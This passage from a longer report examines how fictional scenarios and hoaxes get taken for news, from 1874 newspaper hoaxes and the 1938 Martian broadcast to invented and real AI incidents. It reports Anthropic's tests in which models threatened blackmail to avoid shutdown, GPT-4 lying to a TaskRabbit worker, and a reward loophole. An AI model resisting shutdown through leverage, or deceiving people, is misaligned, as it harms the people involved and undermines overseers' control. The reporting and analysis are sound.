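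The memo would have had to frighten investors far more than it did to help cause the crash it described. Edwards cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10 percent fall in share prices, if it lasted through the second quarter, would reduce American economic growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. If the effect is proportional, a lasting fall of 1 percent would reduce growth by about 0.05 points.

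### Officials among the readers

Share prices give a daily record of what investors did, but there is much less evidence of what governments did. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, which is unusually direct evidence that a scenario reached the top of a government. Douthat also asked whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

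The same worry drives the catastrophic "race" ending of *AI 2027*, but a reader can still finish the story more afraid of losing the race than of winning it. Two months after the interview, the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Vance's reading evidently did not turn the government towards a slowdown. It would also be hard to show that the scenario encouraged the race, since the administration already favoured one.

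*Europe 2031* reached officials faster. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, called it the talk of Brussels technology circles within about two weeks of its publication in June 2026. Nicolás Casares, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, commented on it in ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained*, and according to press reports, people involved in British-German talks also read it.

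Two days after *Europe 2031* came out, Schaefer writes, the US government demanded that Anthropic keep its latest Fable model from foreigners and from anyone outside the United States. The scenario had imagined restrictions of that kind for 2029, and the real demand helped it gain attention. Officials who read it that week may have been looking for help with a real problem. If so, the American demand did more than the scenario to make them consider the subject.

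As with the army manoeuvres after *The Battle of Dorking*, agreement between a scenario and later policy doesn't prove that the scenario changed a decision. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. *Europe 2031* also calls for many more data centres, but the Commission presented its proposal a week before the scenario appeared. Had the scenario come out first, campaigners could easily have credited it with the policy.

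Officials can also reject a scenario, as the White House economist did with Citrini's. Shah used the attention to call for a tax on gains from AI to cushion job losses. The case for that tax depends partly on the scenario's disputed claim that spending would fall. If Krugman is right that spending would hold up, governments would not need the tax to prevent a slump, though they might still want it to help people who had lost their jobs.

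### A remedy that comes with the plot

*Europe 2031* proposes that officials create special zones with faster permits for data centres and partner with American companies to build them, in return for guarantees about access to AI and control of the infrastructure. Several critics accept that Europe is in trouble but object to these proposals.

von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, argues that the fictional form itself helps the proposals avoid scrutiny. Instead of setting out their assumptions, the authors put them in a story about a European official and a German entrepreneur, and the emotional tone leads readers to accept debatable premises. To make the point, von Thun opens with a story that uses the same technique to reach a very different conclusion. If two equally gripping stories can support opposite policies, neither story is a reason to prefer one of them.

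The experiment with the fictional climate march makes this worry plausible, because its viewers saw marches more favourably afterwards. Readers of *Europe 2031*, in which Europe suffers for lack of data centres, may likewise come to see data centres more favourably, but nobody has tested this.

Readers can also miss what a number implies. *Europe 2031* proposes that Europe should have 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, says that this sounds modest, then works out how much electricity it would take. If demand for computing grows tenfold, as the scenario assumes, 15 percent comes to 55 gigawatts. Over a full year (8,760 hours), that is about 480 terawatt-hours, more than Germany used in 2024. The target may still be right, but a government would have to find that power, and a reader absorbed in the characters' troubles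 is unlikely to do the calculation.

Other critics told Schaefer that the policy would not achieve its own aims. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said that spending public money on data centres with American partners would give Europe "a false sense of security". He preferred to build on existing strengths, such as chip-making machines and specialised AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought Europe should not copy the American model because of the safety risks, and said the story left out European successes such as the code of practice for large AI models. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe found the portrait of naive officials unfair. Readers who believe that portrait also have less reason to listen when officials object to the policy.

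One of their objections is serious. The Commission has written that the "sovereign cloud" services American companies offer don't solve the central problem, because the data is still subject to foreign law and the supplier may be able to disrupt the service. *Europe 2031* asks for guarantees on both points, without a settled way to enforce them.

Daan Juijn, one of the authors, answered that Europe has few companies able to build data centres on the necessary scale. He told Science|Business that he would prefer European owners and sustainable power but no longer thinks that feasible, and that Europe needs something to rely on while it builds its own industry. His co-author Alex Petropoulos argued that the world can build only a limited number of data centres each year, so the question is how many should be in the United States. Juijn also defended the focus on bargaining power. The EU's AI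 law assumes that American companies will follow European rules to keep European customers, but if computing power becomes scarce, those companies could sell all of it elsewhere.

The authors also listed their recommendations separately from the story and published an explainer, in which they say that they left out other dangers of AI to concentrate on European sovereignty. Within two weeks, specialists at a conference in Leuven were disputing the proposals. The story seems to have attracted scrutiny from readers like these. Von Thun's objection applies better to people who read only the novella, and Schaefer notes that the argument connecting the proposals to AI safety appears only in the accompanying questions and answers.

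The two sides disagree about whether American data centres on European soil would give Europe power over the United States or the reverse. Juijn answers that in the worst case Europe could cut off the data centres' electricity. That threat would work if the centres mostly served customers elsewhere, because the American owner would then lose more than Europe. If they mostly served European hospitals, companies and ministries, Europe would be switching off its own services, and the American owner could also threaten to shut those services down from a distance by withdrawing the software. The outcome depends on the contracts, who uses the machines and who could replace them soonest. The authors could defend their proposal on those points without the story.

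## Invented events taken for news in the press and in broadcasting

Many of the investors who sold shares after the Citrini memo knew that the crash it described was imaginary. In other cases, people believed that invented events were really happening. The authors had said that the events were fictional, but most of these people missed the notice or came across it too late.

### Two newspaper warnings

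On Monday, 9 November 1874, the New York Herald reported that a keeper at the Central Park zoo had poked a rhinoceros with a stick, and that the animal had killed him, smashed the other cages and let out the lions, tigers and leopards. According to the story, 49 people were dead and about 200 hurt. It filled six columns on page three, which served as the front page because the first two pages carried only advertisements. Museum of Hoaxes' *The Central Park Zoo Escape (text)* reproduces the full article. It has the kind of detail a reader would expect in a real disaster report: a count of unidentified bodies, criticism of two named police commissioners, and a proclamation in which the mayor orders citizens to stay indoors until the animals are caught.

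The Herald stated in the last paragraph, in small print and after more than 10,000 words, that "not one word of it is true." It then asked how well New York was prepared for such a catastrophe.

Thomas Connery, an editor at the paper, explained the plan in 1893, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Central Park Zoo Escape*. He had watched a leopard nearly escape while keepers were moving it, and he wanted to warn the city. He thought a column scolding the zoo would be too dull, so he decided on "a harmless little hoax". He rejected the first draft because it was too obviously invented and gave the job to another writer. A less plausible story might not have fooled readers who stopped before the end.

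Sides (2014), a popular historian, describes New Yorkers hurrying to the piers to escape by boat, staying in all day, or marching into the park with loaded rifles. *A Gigantic Hoax* (Papers Past), a New Zealand newspaper report from February 1875, adds that women who had read only the headlines fainted, that parents took thousands of children home from school, and that some people were said to have died of fright. Connery claimed that the state's governor, who shoots a tiger in the story, really did go out that morning with a rifle.

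Much of this evidence is poor. Connery was writing nineteen years later about his own most famous idea, and the New Zealand report appeared three months afterwards on the other side of the world. The anecdotes also vary. Connery has the editor of the New York Times running out of his house waving two pistols. Sides has the Times's city editor going to police headquarters to complain that the Herald had been given the story first, and says the man with two revolvers was one of the Herald's war correspondents. Both could be true, but details often move from one person to another as a story is retold.

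The best evidence that readers believed the story comes from the days just after publication. The New York Times printed letters from readers who said the story had terrified them, and reported that a group of citizens had asked the district attorney whether he could prosecute the Herald, which he never did. The Times was a rival and had reason to make the Herald look bad. Its coverage is therefore good evidence that the story deceived some readers, but weak evidence of how many.

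The story may have worked as a warning. Even the Times, which called it "intensely stupid and unfeeling", agreed that the cages were flimsy. According to Sides, the zoo repaired them. The Herald reported no loss of readers.

Three months later, the Chicago Times ran a similar front-page story, headed "Burned Alive!", in which a gas burner falls over in a crowded theatre and the audience burns to death in the rush for the exit. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Chicago Theater Fire* gives the toll as 157 bodies, while another page on the same site puts it at more than 200 and says the newspaper named 108 of the dead.

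This time the article had a notice at each end. The first, eleven rows below the main headline, read "Description of a Suppositious Holocaust Likely to Occur Any Night". "Suppositious" means imaginary, and "holocaust" then meant a great destruction by fire, but the Museum of Hoaxes doubts that many readers understood the phrase. The second notice explained that no such fire had happened yet and that most of the city's theatres were fire hazards. The history site Bunk calls the article a cautionary tale rather than a hoax. The paper intended it as a warning, but a reader who missed both notices had no way of knowing that.

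Many angry letters arrived. The rival Chicago Tribune reported that one woman had collapsed and gone insane after finding her husband's name among the victims. Further down the same page, the Tribune admitted that it had made her up. Anyone who stopped reading before the admission would have believed an invented report, as readers of the original story had.

The 1875 story described a real danger and may have made the public more aware of it, but it did not make Chicago's theatres safe. In December 1903 a fire at the city's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people.

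### *The War of the Worlds* and its late listeners

On 30 October 1938, the CBS radio network broadcast a play based on H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. Orson Welles directed it and played the main part. Most of it sounded like dance music interrupted by news bulletins, which reported explosions on Mars and then a landing in New Jersey.

CBS did label the broadcast as fiction. According to the transcript in Wellesnet's *‘The War of the Worlds’ radio script from October 30, 1938* (2013), the announcer began by naming the network, Welles, his Mercury Theatre company and "The War of the Worlds by H. G. Wells". Potter (2003), in *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*, an article based on letters in the US National Archives, counts four announcements in all.

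The announcements naming the programme were badly spaced for anyone who missed the first. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*, the first draft gave half the hour to bulletins and half to a survivor's wanderings. The company thought it was dull, so it lengthened the bulletins and shortened the rest. That pushed the station break, when the announcer would name the programme again, to about two-thirds of the way through. Someone who tuned in just after the opening had to wait almost 40 minutes for the break, and someone who joined at a random moment in between waited about 20 minutes on average. The delay was also misleading because listeners expected a play to stop for a station break at half past eight and real emergency news to continue without one.

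The producers also cut a character's reference to "last night's massacre", which would have shown that the story covered several days. One actor studied a recording of the reporter who had watched the airship *Hindenburg* burn, and another played a cabinet secretary in a voice very like President Roosevelt's. Connery had made his zoo story more convincing because he wanted people to believe it for a while, but Welles's colleagues denied for decades that they had wanted this. They thought Martians were too silly to fool anyone, and they were trying to avoid being laughed at.

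The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril published a study of the audience, *The Invasion from Mars*, in 1940. An extract in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1940) compares two surveys: one for CBS, of 920 listeners interviewed in the week after the broadcast, and one by George Gallup's polling institute.

| | CBS survey | Gallup's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned in late | 42% | 61% |
| Heard the beginning and still took the play for news | 12% | 4% |

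In both surveys, people who tuned in late were much more likely to think they were hearing news. Welles's broadcast aired at the same time as the week's most popular programme, a ventriloquist comedy show with an audience nearly ten times as large. Some of that show's listeners changed stations when its first act ended. Two-thirds of the latecomers in the CBS survey had not been looking for any particular programme, so they had no reason to expect a play.

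The second row of the table is more troubling for anyone who relies on an opening label. Cantril looked at 54 people from the CBS survey who had heard the beginning and been fooled anyway. (That is about 6 percent of 920, so the 12 percent must refer to a smaller group.) About a tenth said they had paid no attention to the announcements, but 33 said the interruption had seemed authentic. Many of these people believed the announcement that a play was starting, but thought the bulletins were real news interrupting it. Networks had repeatedly broken into their programmes with news a month earlier, during the Munich crisis, when Germany was threatening Czechoslovakia.

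### How large was the panic?

The next morning, The New York Times' *Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact* (1938) described a "wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners that disrupted households and caused traffic jams. Later accounts described a larger panic. Potter writes that nine to twelve million people heard the play and that it frightened at least a million of them into some kind of action.

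The million comes from Cantril, who multiplied three estimates. He put the audience at six million. In Gallup's survey, 28 percent of listeners said they had believed the broadcast was news, and 70 percent of those said it had frightened or disturbed them:

6,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1,200,000

People can be disturbed by a broadcast without acting on it. One review of Cantril's book, on the Orwell Society's site, kept that distinction, saying the panic had affected well over a million people "in some degree". Time's *Radio*, another review, turned the same number into 1,200,000 people who "ran for the exits, peered down the pike for Martian invaders" or otherwise behaved oddly.

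Historians have since disputed the story of a mass panic. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have made the fullest case against it, beginning with the small size of the audience. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only about 2 percent were listening to Welles, according to the Library of Congress (2016). Pooley and Socolow also found little physical evidence of a panic. Socolow reports in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that nobody died, no suicide could be traced to the broadcast, hospitals saw no surge of patients, and calls to the police rose in only a few places. The famous photograph of a farmer waiting for the Martians with a gun was staged for *Life* magazine.

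The newspapers' evidence was thin. W. Joseph Campbell, another historian of the press, read dozens of reports from the following day and told Big Think in *Halloween’s Media Myth* that they were largely anecdotal. In a passage quoted by Snopes, he wrote that many were built from brief wire-service items. Newspapers also had a motive. Socolow told WNYC Studios in 2013 that they had been losing advertising to radio for years and now had a chance to show that radio could not be trusted.

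Although Cantril's study looked like independent confirmation, it could not show what share of the audience was frightened. His team interviewed 135 people, and Potter notes that it chose 100 of them because they were known to have been upset by the play. The interviews can still help explain why those people were frightened. Socolow adds that the researchers collected more than 12,000 newspaper articles, tried to trace the people named in them, and found fewer than six.

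The figures in circulation count very different things:

| What the figure counts | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Households listening when the telephone rang | 2% | Survey during the broadcast |
| People who heard at least part of the play | 6 million, or 9 to 12 million | Cantril; Potter |
| People it frightened or disturbed | 1.2 million | Cantril's multiplication |
| People who fled outdoors | Fewer than 50 | Pooley and Socolow |

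The last estimate comes from *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018), which calls it a generous reading of recent research, particularly that of the historian A. Brad Schwartz. Even some of those few people may have run without having heard the play, because a worried relative telephoned.

The revision can also go too far. In a 2013 article quoted by Poynter, Pooley and Socolow wrote that "almost nobody was fooled". Both surveys Cantril used contradict that, unless it means almost nobody in the whole country. Two percent of 130 million people is still 2.6 million, and a survey that asks what people are listening to at one moment misses those who switch over later. Gallup's institute asked people weeks afterwards, when the headlines could have influenced what they remembered, so its 28 percent may be too high. Socolow says the CBS survey showed that people who heard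 the play knew it was a drama, but CBS has never released the full data, so outsiders have only the parts Cantril chose to print.

Some of the trouble was real. The city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, that the play had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours. New York's police headquarters reportedly took more than 2,000 calls in 15 minutes. Such calls are not necessarily evidence of panic. Herta Herzog, who interviewed frightened listeners for Cantril's project within weeks of the broadcast, wrote about people "checking up" on what they had heard. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) shows that this idea became central to Cantril's book, although he gave her little credit. Listeners tried other stations, looked out of the window or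 found the programme in the newspaper. Ringing the police to ask whether Martians had landed was much the same kind of check, but the newspapers counted these calls as hysteria.

The letters don't represent the whole audience any better, because people choose where to write. Of 1,770 letters to CBS's main station, 1,086 were complimentary, as were 91 percent of those to the Mercury Theatre. Only about 40 percent of the 600 or so people who contacted the FCC, where people would go to complain, supported the broadcast. Schwartz, whose book on the broadcast draws on such letters, told Michigan Public (2015) that a small percentage came from people who had been genuinely scared, and that most listeners were not frightened.

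The evidence fits an audience of a few million in which a minority believed the bulletins for a while, many of those people checked, and very few ran. The story of mass panic, the best-known example of the public mistaking fiction for news, is therefore partly false, but careful people have believed it. The next day, the FCC's chairman, Frank McNinch, responded to a broadcast "which the press indicates caused widespread excitement, terror and fright". Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* reprints that statement with an introduction saying that many of the six million listeners panicked. According to WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic* (2013), *Radiolab* was still telling its audience that year that about one listener in twelve had believed the play and that some of them had run out of their homes. Krugman compared the investors who sold shares after the Citrini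 memo to the frightened Americans of 1938.

The people who repeated the story trusted newspapers, then a Princeton study, then each other. They had no label to miss, because newspaper reports don't carry one. Socolow thinks the story also survives because people like to believe that they would never have fallen for the broadcast. The mistake matters to anyone who writes about danger, because an official who believes the legend will expect a frightening story to cause a stampede, when the better-documented reaction in 1938 was jammed telephone lines.

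### Ghosts on the BBC and the end of Belgium

Some later broadcasters copied Welles. On 30 October 1974, exactly 36 years after the original, a station in Providence, Rhode Island, broadcast its own version of *The War of the Worlds*. Listeners complained, and Kahn records that the FCC sanctioned the station for failing to make "sufficiently explicit announcements at the proper times".

Television producers can have famous presenters report an invented event. On Halloween night in 1992, about 11 million people in Britain watched the BBC's *Ghostwatch*, which looked like a live investigation of a haunted house in London. Michael Parkinson, one of the country's best-known interviewers, presented it from a studio, and Sarah Greene, whom children knew from their own programmes, reported from the house. The BBC had recorded it months earlier from a script. It broadcast the programme in a drama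 slot with a writer's credit at the start, and printed a cast list in its listings magazine. Viewers who wanted to check, as Herzog's listeners had, could ring a number on the screen and hear a recorded message explaining that the programme was fiction, but so many rang that a lot of them heard only an engaged tone.

Two doctors later described in the *British Medical Journal* two ten-year-old boys who had needed treatment for severe anxiety after watching the programme. The parents of an 18-year-old who killed himself five days after the broadcast blamed the programme, though a single case can't establish whether it was the cause. They complained to the broadcasting standards regulator, which ruled in 1995 that the BBC should have done more than hint at the deception. Hints such as credits and a cast list work for viewers who already suspect something.

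On 13 December 2006, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, RTBF, interrupted its evening schedule to announce that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of the country, had declared independence. Its regular newsreader presented the report, its correspondents described the king's departure, and real politicians played along. RTBF wanted to start a debate about a break-up that some Flemish politicians openly favoured. A caption at the start told viewers that this was "perhaps not" fiction, which suggested that the report might be real. About half an hour in, RTBF put the notice "This is fiction" on the screen at the insistence of the minister responsible for broadcasting.

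About half a million people watched. In a survey afterwards, 89 percent of viewers said they had believed the report at first, and 6 percent said they still believed it after the caption appeared. Viewers may be reluctant to admit how long they were fooled, and some would have worked it out without the caption, but the drop is too large for embarrassment alone to explain. It suggests that a blunt notice works quickly on people who are still watching, although it can't reach those who have already switched off and called their relatives.

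The caption only had to make clear whether one event had happened. As with *Murder at the Mall*, the story could still have changed people's wider beliefs. A viewer could accept at once that Belgium still existed, yet come away more convinced that it was about to break up.

### Exercises that became "proof" of a plan

Even a perfectly labelled pandemic exercise can cause its organisers trouble years later if something like it happens. On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201 in New York. Officials and executives discussed an invented coronavirus that spreads from pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in eighteen months. The organisers had made mock news broadcasts to set the scene, and posted the videos online.

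Within three months a real coronavirus was spreading from China. People first misread the exercise as a forecast and shared its figure of 65 million deaths as an estimate for the new disease. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins center said in a statement that it had made no prediction. As the pandemic went on, others circulated the exercise as evidence that its organisers had planned the outbreak.

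The same happened to an older document from the same center. *The SPARS Pandemic*, from 2017, is a training scenario in risk communication for health officials who have to explain a new vaccine to a suspicious public. It follows another invented coronavirus from 2025 to 2028, and its authors described it as hypothetical. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people shared its cover and selected pages as a leaked timetable.

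A stronger fiction label would have done little for these readers, who were impressed because they knew the text was older than the outbreak. Someone who suspects a plot can accept that Event 201 was an exercise, because plotters might rehearse too. It is more useful to explain why the coincidence was less surprising than it seemed. Coronaviruses had already caused two deadly outbreaks, SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012, so a planner looking for a realistic threat had good reason to choose one. Researchers at Johns Hopkins had also run exercises on smallpox in 2001 and on an engineered virus in 2018, and no such pandemic followed. If experts regularly rehearse the likeliest disasters, a real disaster will usually resemble some earlier exercise, and people will notice that exercise without ever hearing of the others.

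People who write AI scenarios can expect the same treatment. If a company's AI system escapes its control in a way that resembles *AI 2027*, some people will take the resemblance as proof that the scenario's writers, or AI companies, knew what was coming.

### Why the notices failed

Tuning in late is the best-supported explanation, because two surveys measured it in 1938. Newspaper readers can miss a notice in a similar way if they stop reading early. The Herald put its notice where only the most patient readers would find it, so a woman who read just the headlines was no better off than a listener who tuned in at twenty past eight. The Chicago Times put its notice nearer the top, but readers could still miss the warning because it was eleven lines down and used words that people don't know.

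A trusted format makes a story look real and also affects how people treat what comes next. Radio listeners had learned that a bulletin takes priority over the programme it interrupts, so they gave the bulletins in Welles's play more weight than the announcement that it was a play. RTBF's newsreader had the same effect on viewers who knew that television also shows fiction. When an author borrows such a format, as Citrini Research did with the investment memo, readers approach the story with the habits they have learned from that format.

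To be taken for news, an invented threat must also be plausible, though perhaps only in outline. Few adults in 1938 expected Martians, but many expected a war, and some of the people Cantril's team interviewed had assumed that the invaders were Germans. New Yorkers had seen the zoo's cages, and Belgians had heard politicians argue for independence. Writers of warnings choose dangers for their plausibility, so the stories most worth telling are also the easiest to mistake for news.

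Copying differs from the other three causes because the author cannot control it. The Herald's editors could have moved their notice, and CBS could have repeated its announcement at half past eight, but nobody at Johns Hopkins could add a caption to a clip on a stranger's account. Some stories have no notice at all, such as the rogue drone story of 2023, which began as a speaker's remarks at a conference. Even a careful author usually puts the notice in one place and the memorable details in another, so a photograph of a single page of the SPARS scenario can show a virus, a vaccine and a date without the word "hypothetical".

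## Invented AI incidents believed and real ones doubted

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that killed its operator. He used the past tense and "we", as people do when describing things they have done. He did not tell his audience that the story was invented, whereas careful readers of the New York Herald's zoo story could find a notice saying so.

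### How a thought experiment became an Air Force test

In the story, the Air Force trains an AI-controlled drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earns points for each site it destroys, but a human operator has the final say on each strike. When the operator says no, the drone kills the operator. The trainers then deduct points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) recounts that Hamilton wanted to show that nobody can talk about AI and autonomy without talking about ethics.

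The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a long summary by two of its editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The summary covered the drone in a few lines under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" (Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) The table follows the story from there. It uses the dates in Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*, a tweet quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), and Vice's original headline, preserved in Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*.

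| Date in 2023 | Where the story appeared | Wording | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 May | Hamilton's talk | "We were training it in simulation" | Any statement that the events were hypothetical |
| 26 May | Conference summary | "one simulated test" | Who ran the test, when, and with what software |
| 31 May | Posts on Twitter | "The AI then started attacking the human operators" | The word "simulation", except in an attached screenshot |
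| 1 June | Vice's headline | "Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test" | Any reply from the Air Force |
| 2 June | Correction to the summary | "a hypothetical 'thought experiment'" | Most of the people who had already read the story |

People made two mistakes about this story. Some thought a drone had killed a real person, and others thought the Air Force had run a simulation in which a drone killed an imaginary one. The update notes in Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* show that its editors initially corrected only the first mistake. On the evening of 1 June, they put quotation marks around "kills" in the headline and stressed that nobody had died. A little over four hours later, they changed the headline again because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. The article's web address still contains the original headline.

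The Air Force's denial was also confusing. In Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), the Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek says that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal." But Hamilton had described a test, so more context would not have helped, and an anecdote is usually about something that happened. Stefanek was clearer in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, saying, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. He added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

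Some people missed the correction, and others did not believe it. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, found an Instagram video from 2 June still claiming that a drone in training "had a mind of its own." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the story had confirmed the worst fears of people who distrust the military, so the retraction made no difference to them. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t* dismissed the story, then speculated that the government might be hiding a real test, but admitted that there was no evidence of this.

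Readers have reason to distrust the Air Force's denial, since it would probably have issued one whether or not it had run the test. Full Fact handled this better than most. It said it could not verify what simulations the Air Force had run, but that the claim's only source had since withdrawn it.

Several experts had doubted the story before the denial. Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who had criticised *Slaughterbots*, told DefenseScoop that AI systems trained with points do surprising things, but rarely because they understand the situation and turn on whoever controls them. More often, he said, they take their instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause *Tetris* just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

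### An invented executive and a real threat

Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025 are harder to describe correctly, because the AI's behaviour was real although the setting was fictional. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that researchers gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude wrote to him, threatening to tell his wife and superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had not written the threat or told Claude to make one.

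The researchers then ran a similar test on 16 models from several companies, up to 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and its older GPT-4o in 15 percent. These figures do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers had instructed the models to serve American interests, then had the company turn away from that goal. They also closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any replacement would share his views. Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside tests.

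Testing an AI model in a fictional scenario is like crash-testing a car. The passenger is a dummy, but the car really does crumple, and engineers learn from it. Unlike a car, though, an AI model might be able to tell that it is in a test. Researchers therefore asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. One would expect the opposite if Claude had only been playing along with an obvious drama, although what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

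Headlines about the tests often didn't mention that the scenarios were fictional. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reads like a description of what the product normally does. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) suggests that a real engineer had been unfaithful. Both articles explained further down that the company was fictional, but many people see only the headline.

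Summaries had the same problem. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) is an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. It mentions "research experiments" and describes blackmail threats "against engineers", but its summary does not show that the engineers were invented. A note labels the summary as AI-generated.

The tests were in the news again a year later, when Anthropic traced the behaviour partly to stories about evil AI in Claude's training data. Siddell (2026) called the invented executive a "human user" in the headline *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*. The article did say that the software had been "installed in a fictional company", but a reader could easily take that odd phrase for a slip. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) opened more carefully, calling the company, the executive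 and the affair each "fictional".

A correct sentence has to say what was invented, what the model did, and under what conditions. For example:

*In tests set in an invented company, Claude Opus 4 usually threatened to expose an invented executive's affair when researchers had left it no other obvious way to avoid being replaced.*

Lack of space is a poor excuse for a headline to omit that the blackmail happened in a fictional test scenario, since "In test, Anthropic AI blackmails fictional boss to avoid shutdown" is one word shorter than the BBC's headline.

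### Retellings that leave out the instructions

A retelling can also keep the AI's behaviour but leave out what the researchers told it to do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the example of a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. In his version, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for small jobs, to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

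Transcripts from the organisation that ran the test show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person. They had also given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and they reminded it of its task when it lost track. GPT-4 came up with the excuse about eyesight on its own. Harari had not made anything up, because OpenAI's official account of the test also left out the instructions.

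The full story is less alarming than Harari's version, but a system that lies to a stranger to finish its task is still worth knowing about. Even a critic can find it difficult to retell such a test accurately. Four days after publishing the essay, Quanta Magazine corrected its description of how the researchers had intervened.

In one version of Anthropic's tests, the researchers gave the models no goal to defend, and the threat of replacement alone made some of them misbehave. That is hard to reconcile with Quanta Magazine's argument that people have no reason to fear AI systems that trick them to avoid being shut down, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, took Anthropic's results as support for an old warning that an AI pursuing a goal will by default use any strategy that might work, including a crime.

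The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that an intelligent agent doesn't have to pursue a goal by first gathering all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop it. A person sent to fetch coffee doesn't do that. Anthropic's tests partly support both her view and the opposing one. None of the models misbehaved when they faced no threat and no conflict over goals, but most did when they faced both.

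### Jokes without their labels in AI search

An AI search tool finds web pages that seem relevant to a question and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Many people read the answer without opening the pages, so they see a page's fiction label only if the answer includes it.

On 1 April 2020 Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life, published a story claiming that the Welsh town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He had invented the number and a quote from a resident. That afternoon he marked the story as an April Fools' joke. By the next day a larger news site had copied it without his permission, and he could not get the copy removed. Five years later, as he describes in the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he searched for his old stories and found that Google's AI summary repeated the claim,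 with the word "reportedly". A website for learner drivers had also repeated it.

Black did what most people would ask of him and labelled the story a joke the same day, but he could label only his own page. SAYS's *Google’s AI Fell For An April Fools’ Joke* suggests that language models can recognise satire from well-known sites such as The Onion but struggle with a joke on a site that otherwise publishes real news. This is a reasonable guess, and people have the same difficulty. The story was also believable, since Cwmbran is a planned town with a lot of roundabouts. Black said the experience had put him off publishing another fake story.

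An invented report can also be mistaken for a real one when its own text says it is made up. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to find out whether chatbots would repeat it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that no other scientist has reviewed). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

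By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT discussed whether users' symptoms matched it. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had only described discoloured eyelids. The answers to the second group are more worrying, because someone who has never heard of a disease has no reason to suspect it is a joke.

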